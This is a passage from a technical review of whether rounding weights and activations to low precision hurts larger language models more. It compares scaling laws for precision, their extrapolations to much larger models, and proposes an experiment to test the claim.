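The comparison across sizes used a better scale factor, chosen to minimise the error in the weights. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In the OPT family it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. Two of the Pythia models never reached a deficit of 0.5 logits, even with 40 and 170 heads rounded, so careful 4-bit rounding does little damage to these heads.

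The paper's subtitle, "Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale", goes further than this evidence. The experiments cover one skill, on prompts built from 30 templates, and round only the heads that perform it. They leave the copy-suppression heads intact, which a real 4-bit model would also round. The remaining harm was also small, since Pythia-12B normally favours the right name by 4.3 logits and losing 0.38 would rarely change its answer. When Gupta and colleagues removed a random half of the eligible heads instead, repair varied around zero with no clear trend with model size.

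### A standard Transformer that lost more as it widened

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* measures overall accuracy instead of one skill, and there too the wider of two standard models suffered more from rounding. The table gives the average accuracy of that pair, and of residual-free models of about the same sizes, on eight common-sense and reading tests, in percent:

| Weights and activations | Standard, 194M | Standard, 730M | Residual-free, 194M | Residual-free, 730M |
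|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 45.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit integer activations | 44.8 | 38.9 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
| 8-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 39.2 | 36.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| 8-bit weights, 6-bit activations | 34.5 | 34.9 | 41.2 | 35.0 |

With weights and activations both in 8 bits, the smaller standard model lost 6.0 points and the larger one lost 12.2. Guessing would score about 35% on these tests, so the larger model lost almost all of its above-chance score, while the smaller one kept about 39%.

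Outliers are the likely cause. A residual connection carries extreme values forward unchanged, whereas a layer without one mixes all the dimensions and averages the extremes away. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. In a matched pair of models, it averaged 115 after training in the standard model and 0.01 in the one without residual connections.

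The rounding method used one scale factor for a whole matrix of activations, a crude approach that failed on the largest models in the LLM.int8() experiments. SmoothQuant, a better method, barely helped the smaller standard model and was not tested on the larger one. Without residual connections, the larger model still lost more than the smaller one with 6-bit activations (10.7 points versus 2.3). Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

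### How these findings fit together

Considering weights and activations separately resolves most of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues rounded only the weights, so outliers in the activations could stay in 16 bits. The LLM.int8() and residual-free experiments also rounded activations, using scale factors that outliers could enlarge. Larger models tolerated rounding better than smaller ones when only the weights were rounded, but worse when activations were rounded too. The training experiments showed a similar but smaller difference. Larger models kept about the same share of their effective parameters as smaller ones with 4-bit weights, but a smaller share with 4-bit activations.

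The harm from activations also depends on the number format, since LLM.int8() eliminated it without changing the model. Smaller quantization groups, rotations and gates can also weaken the link between model size and harm. Larger models would appear more fragile on a chip that has to use one scale factor for a whole matrix, but might appear no more fragile on a chip with flexible formats.

The self-repair result is compatible with larger models' advantage in weight rounding because it holds the damage constant. Total harm is the damage from rounding multiplied by the share that gets through. If the shares in Pythia applied generally, 55% would get through in the small model and 91% in the large one, so the large model would still be harmed less if rounding did less than about 60% as much damage to it. Zhou and colleagues found that rounding does less damage in larger models, but they studied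 Qwen3 and measured error in every layer, not the contribution of particular heads.

Their finding that larger models amplify errors less is harder to reconcile with weaker repair. The two processes may differ, since a layer can dampen small errors spread over many dimensions without replacing a specific missing signal. Neither group tested this, which would require rounding all the weights of the same models and measuring both the spread of error and the repair of individual skills.

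## Extending the trends to far larger models

Many of the scaling laws for precision come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, but the claim matters most for models hundreds of times larger. For each main study, the table lists the largest model and the most training data used, including in runs that only checked a fitted law, and the scale to which the researchers extrapolated their conclusions.

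| Study | Largest model tested | Most training data | Conclusion extended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 416 million parameters | about 3 billion tokens | 4 quadrillion parameters |
| Kumar and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 26 billion | 405 billion parameters, 100,000 tokens per parameter |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 12 billion | 206 billion | 405 billion parameters, 100 trillion tokens |
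| Cao and colleagues | 14 billion | varies by model | more than 70 billion parameters |
| Chen and colleagues | 973 million | 200 billion | larger models and more data, no limit given |
| Sun and colleagues | 679 million in most runs | 100 billion | budgets of 10³¹ operations |
| Kim and colleagues | 910 million | 35.8 billion | budgets above 5 × 10²² operations |

Some groups checked their predictions on models larger than those they had fitted, but none went far. Kumar and colleagues went from 220 million parameters to 1.6 billion, a factor of seven. Wang and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1-bit model 4.5 times larger than any in their fit, and Chen and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 1.6. The model sizes in the last column exceed the largest ones tested by factors of about 5 (Cao and colleagues) to about 10 million (Anderson and colleagues).

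### An optical computer for 4 quadrillion parameters

The largest extrapolation is in *Optical Transformers*. The widest model that Anderson and colleagues simulated had a width of 1,536 and 416 million parameters by their count, or about 340 million by the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width². They estimated the energy use of a hypothetical model with a width of 655,360, 800 layers and 4 quadrillion parameters.

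They assumed that each dot product needs the same total number of photons at any width. Their energy estimate starts from 1,500 photons per multiplication at width 192, which is more than the 340 they reported elsewhere for that model. The giant model would then need

1,500 × 192 / 655,360 ≈ 0.44

photons per multiplication, or about 0.1 if the starting figure is 340. Using less than one photon per multiplication is physically possible because the detector adds up the whole dot product and still receives about 290,000 photons.

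Anderson and colleagues also suggested that models with more than 10 billion parameters might already need less than one photon per multiplication. But under their constant-total rule, a model would reach that threshold only at a width of about 65,000. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has a width of 12,288 and would need about five photons per multiplication. The suggestion depends on the unusually low photon use of their largest simulated model.

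The optical system's estimated energy advantage over NVIDIA's A100 chip is about 8,500 times for the giant model. The A100 uses about 300 femtojoules per multiplication, so the optical system would use about 0.035 femtojoules, including less than 0.0001 for light. If the photon trend failed completely and every multiplication still took 1,500 photons, light would use 0.24 femtojoules, but the advantage would still be about 1,100 times. If the trend held but the output needed three more bits of precision, the system would need 64 times as many photons. Light would then use about an eighth of the original 0.035 femtojoules, and the output converters would use about eight times as much energy as before.

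The projection is weakest on hardware. A single feed-forward layer of the giant model would fill 170,000 optical units, each holding 10 million weights. Splitting the layer means reloading the inputs for every piece, and with 100 million weights per processor, the energy advantage peaks at some model size and then shrinks. Errors with a common cause also grow with width. Under the condition Semenova, Larger and Brunner derived, shared noise would dominate independent noise of equal strength at this width unless the average weight were below about 0.12% of the typical weight.

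Developers also add parameters by using mixtures of experts, as in many of the largest recent models. Adding experts doesn't lengthen any dot product, so a model can grow a great deal without gaining from the averaging that makes wide layers attractive for optical computing.

### A forecast for 100 trillion training tokens

Ouyang and colleagues predicted that rounding weights to 2 or 3 bits would severely damage future models, because those models would train on far more data. They expected models in 2025 and 2026 to train on up to 100 trillion tokens. Their joint law gives the following loss gaps at the edge of their experiments and at the scale of the forecast:

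| Model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, 206 billion tokens | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 405 billion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 0.44 | 2.2 | 20 |

A loss gap of 2.2 multiplies perplexity by about nine. The 2-bit figure can't be taken literally, because a model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a total loss of only 10.8. The separate fits for each precision give a smaller 4-bit gap of about 0.32 but nearly the same figures at 3 and 2 bits.

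The forecast is for a hypothetical model 34 times the size of the largest one tested, trained on 485 times as much data as any of them. It extrapolates less in tokens per parameter, since the hypothetical model trains on about 250 and Pythia's smallest models had passed that level. The experiments did not cover a model that is both very large and heavily trained.

Training runs have not grown as fast as Ouyang and colleagues expected, at least where developers publish the figures. Nemotron 3 Super trained on 25 trillion tokens, and Agrusa and colleagues report the same number for the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports 20 trillion for the 550-billion-parameter model. Developers of the strongest closed models rarely disclose their token counts.

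These releases haven't tested the forecast for 2 and 3 bits either, since NVIDIA went no lower than 4. At 4 bits the law predicts a gap in loss of about 0.28 for Super and 0.18 for Ultra, which would raise perplexity by roughly 32% and 20%. On the six benchmarks used for both models, the rounded versions scored only 0.2 points lower on average for Super and 0.1 for Ultra.

This mismatch does not refute the law. NVIDIA had already trained both models in 4 bits and kept sensitive layers in higher precision, and benchmark scores can fail to reflect a change in loss. But the law describes models that are coarsely rounded only after training, and the largest documented 4-bit models were also coarsely rounded during training.

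Ouyang and colleagues suspected that training in low precision would only delay the loss of quality. They trained models of 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters with ternary weights and compared them with 16-bit versions. The ternary models kept up at first and even led, but both later fell behind, the smaller one sooner. The researchers called for results from much longer training runs. BitNet b1.58 2B4T has since been trained on 4 trillion tokens, but it has no 16-bit counterpart against which to measure the gap.

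Forecasts based on the work of Kumar and colleagues were more clearly wrong. When the news site The Decoder reported on that work, Tim Dettmers, co-author of *The case for 4-bit precision*, said that efficient methods such as 8-bit training were reaching their limits, especially for models the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. NVIDIA has since trained a larger model mostly in 4 bits.

### A thousandfold increase in parameters and data

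The laws disagree moderately when a model and its training data both grow tenfold, and the disagreement compounds with each further tenfold step. For a thousandfold increase in both, the gap is multiplied by 1,000^(data exponent − size exponent):

| Law | When rounding happens | Change in the gap | Bits to match the original 4-bit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | after training | ×7.9 | 5.8 |
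| Kumar and colleagues, fitted exponents | after training | ×3.1 | 4.7 |
| Kumar and colleagues, if the exponents were equal | after training | ×1 | 4.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | during training | ×6.9 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | during training | ×0.37 | – |

At a tenfold increase, the highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of 2.8. At a thousandfold increase, they differ by a factor of 21 and point in opposite directions. Kumar and colleagues can reasonably treat their exponents of 0.51 and 0.34 as similar within their experiments, but over a thousandfold increase the difference between them produces a threefold change.

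Even the most favourable figure, 0.37, is not enough to support the claim in its budget sense. With α at 0.30, the gap would have to shrink to about 0.12 of its original value just to keep the share of wasted parameters constant.

The Ultra run allows a rough test of how the amount of training data affects the gap. NVIDIA's three 16-bit branches, which began at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, had starting gaps of 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25%. Over that range, Chen and colleagues' law predicts that the gap will grow by 9%, while the laws with data exponents above 0.5 predict growth of more than 80%. The roughly flat gap fits Chen and colleagues' smaller exponent better, but the branches were short, and all three began before NVIDIA lowered the learning rate.

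### Rival formulas

The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues assume that the gap falls as a power of the number of bits, P^(−5.5), whereas Kumar and colleagues assume that it falls exponentially, as e^(−P/0.59). The table sets both gaps to 1 at 4 bits:

| Weight precision | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 45 | 30 |
| 3 bits | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 4 bits | 1 | 1 |
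| 5 bits | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 6 bits | 0.11 | 0.034 |
| 8 bits | 0.022 | 0.0011 |

The formulas nearly agree between 3 and 4 bits, where the two sets of experiments overlap, but differ by a factor of 19 at 8 bits. For models that grow in both size and data, holding the gap constant takes about 0.22 more bits for each tenfold increase under the exponential law. Under the power law, it takes about 13% more bits each time, so the increments keep growing.

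For models trained with rounded weights, Kumar and colleagues compared several formulas on runs held out from the fit:

| How rounding enters the formula | R² on held-out runs | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer effective parameters | 0.82 | 3 |
| Fewer effective training tokens | 0.74 | 3 |
| Both, with one shared constant | 0.79 | 3 |
| Both, fitted separately | 0.84 | 4 |
| Power law in size and precision | 0.75 | 2 |
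| Separate power law in precision alone | 0.71 | 2 |

They chose the formula with fewer effective parameters because it was simple and easy to interpret, and noted that several others fit reasonably well. These formulas make different predictions for larger models. If rounding reduces the effective parameter count, a larger model trained on the same data has a smaller gap. If it reduces the effective number of tokens, or adds a term that depends only on precision, the gap stays the same as the model grows. Scores of 0.82 and 0.74 on small models are weak evidence for which formula holds at much larger sizes.

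Kim and colleagues argue that part of the gap never goes away. Suppose a model has one weight, its loss is (weight − ¼)², and its arithmetic allows only whole numbers. The best rounded weight is 0, with a loss of 1/16. Training updates a precise copy of the weight, starting at ½, which rounds to 1. The gradient then pushes the copy below ½, so it rounds to 0, and three smaller pushes bring it back to ½. The rounded weight repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and the average loss stays 1/8 above the best rounded loss. Smaller training steps don't help, because they shrink every push in the same proportion.

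Their law therefore adds two error terms, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, that depend only on the number format. They trained Qwen3-type models in 375 runs. They tested the law by fitting it to the smaller models and predicting the losses of the largest, and by fitting it to the shorter runs and predicting the losses of the longest. Across these tests and a similar set on published Llama-type runs, the mean squared error was 1.6 to 11 times lower than for a law without the two terms. Leaving out the forward term tripled the error, while leaving out the backward term barely changed it.

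If rounding causes a persistent error, the best precision rises with the training budget, because the other parts of the loss shrink and the rounding error makes up more of what is left. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit and 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast, then under the law the forward pass should switch to 8 bits at about 10²⁰ operations and both passes at about 5 × 10²². The second threshold is about 250 times the size of the group's largest run. By the usual count of 6 × active parameters × tokens, Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so 8 bits would have been the best choice under the law. NVIDIA used 4 bits and measured a gap below 0.4%, but without an 8-bit run at equal cost, nobody knows which choice was better.

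Theory offers little help in choosing a formula. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls the understanding of low-precision scaling "predominantly empirical" and starts with linear regression, a far simpler problem than training a Transformer.

### What else changes as models grow

The laws vary size, data and precision while holding most other things fixed. Real models change in several ways at once.

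Developers train for very different numbers of tokens per parameter. Ultra trained on about 36, while the model in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained on about 1,500, or 6 trillion tokens in total. Dory's developers used 4 bits for the first 4.5 trillion tokens, at a constant learning rate, then switched to 16 bits while the rate fell, which is when gaps tend to widen. They left no layers in higher precision. An 8-billion-parameter model that Agrusa and colleagues trained with no higher-precision layers diverged after 300 billion tokens. Dory's unusual architecture may explain the difference.

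The parameter count of a mixture of experts can include all the parameters or only the active ones. For Ultra, the Pythia law predicts a gap 1.7 times larger if only the active parameters are counted. Chen and colleagues tested no mixtures of experts, but they point out that these models have many more weights and similar activations, so the balance between the two kinds of rounding error may change.

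The rounding recipe can matter as much as a thousandfold change in scale. Hu trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 160 billion tokens with ten low-precision recipes, and final losses were 0.87% to 6.53% higher than with 16-bit training. In one MXFP4 recipe, adding a fixed Hadamard rotation cut the excess from 6.53% to 2.11%. Whether a larger size helps can also depend on the model's design. In *pQuant* (2026), the gap between 1-bit or 2-bit BitNet models and 16-bit models persisted as the models grew to 1.3 billion parameters. A design that added several 8-bit branches, without using more parameters per token, nearly closed the gap at that size.

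Reasoning length is a harder problem, because the loss gap doesn't measure its effect. Researchers compute loss by having the model predict each next token from correct preceding text, but a model writing a long solution has to continue from its own mistakes. If rounding caused a fatal error on average once every 100,000 tokens, about 99% of 1,000-token answers would avoid one, but only 74% of 30,000-token answers would. Real models can notice and correct some errors, so this calculation is only a guide.

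Ultra's larger losses on tasks with many steps are consistent with this, though a change of serving software may explain part of them. In Brösamle and Eckstein's constructions, a growing model needs very little extra precision for longer tasks. Size might therefore help with long reasoning, unless the largest models also take on much longer tasks.

Length matters in a second way during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes a lot of compute, so there is a strong incentive to use a 4-bit copy of the model for that step while training a more precise copy. The two copies then assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. If the logarithm of each token's probability is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the total for a 10,000-token answer is off by about 1, and the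 answer's probability is off by a factor of nearly three. Errors in a consistent direction would add up much faster.

Developers are already working on recipes for this stage. Kim and colleagues cite one by Ziang Li and the company humans&, *The 4-Bitter Lesson* (2026), which keeps the first and last blocks of the network in higher precision. In Kim and colleagues' own pretraining experiments, using this placement in the backward pass with half the blocks in 4 bits incurred 33% of the full 4-bit penalty, compared with 71% when the middle blocks had the higher precision. None of the scaling laws includes reinforcement learning, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that later training stages may significantly change how a model responds to rounding. SmolLM3's 3-bit gap rose and fell from one stage to the next, which supports this warning.

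### An experiment that would test the claim

Five models of one standard architecture would separate the effects that existing studies mix together. The entries are tokens per parameter:

| | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 | 200 | – |
| 10 billion parameters | – | 20 | 200 |
| 100 billion parameters | – | – | 20 |

Columns with two entries compare model sizes on the same data, and rows with two entries compare amounts of data at the same model size. The diagonal, at 20 tokens per parameter, shows the effect of increasing both a hundredfold. Every run would need its own complete learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run may tolerate rounding better than a finished model. Researchers would train each model once in 16 bits and once in 4 bits, then round the finished 16-bit weights to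 between 2 and 8 bits, using the same method and group size throughout.

The laws make different predictions for the diagonal. Ouyang and colleagues' law predicts that the gap after post-training quantisation will grow fourfold, while Kumar and colleagues' law predicts that it will double. Chen and colleagues' law predicts that the gap from 4-bit training will halve. That gap would have to fall below a quarter of its original value for larger models to waste a smaller share of their parameters. Testing long reasoning would also require the same models to generate increasingly long solutions at each precision.

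The five 16-bit runs would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the figure for Ultra. The 4-bit runs would take the same number of operations but cost less on chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic.
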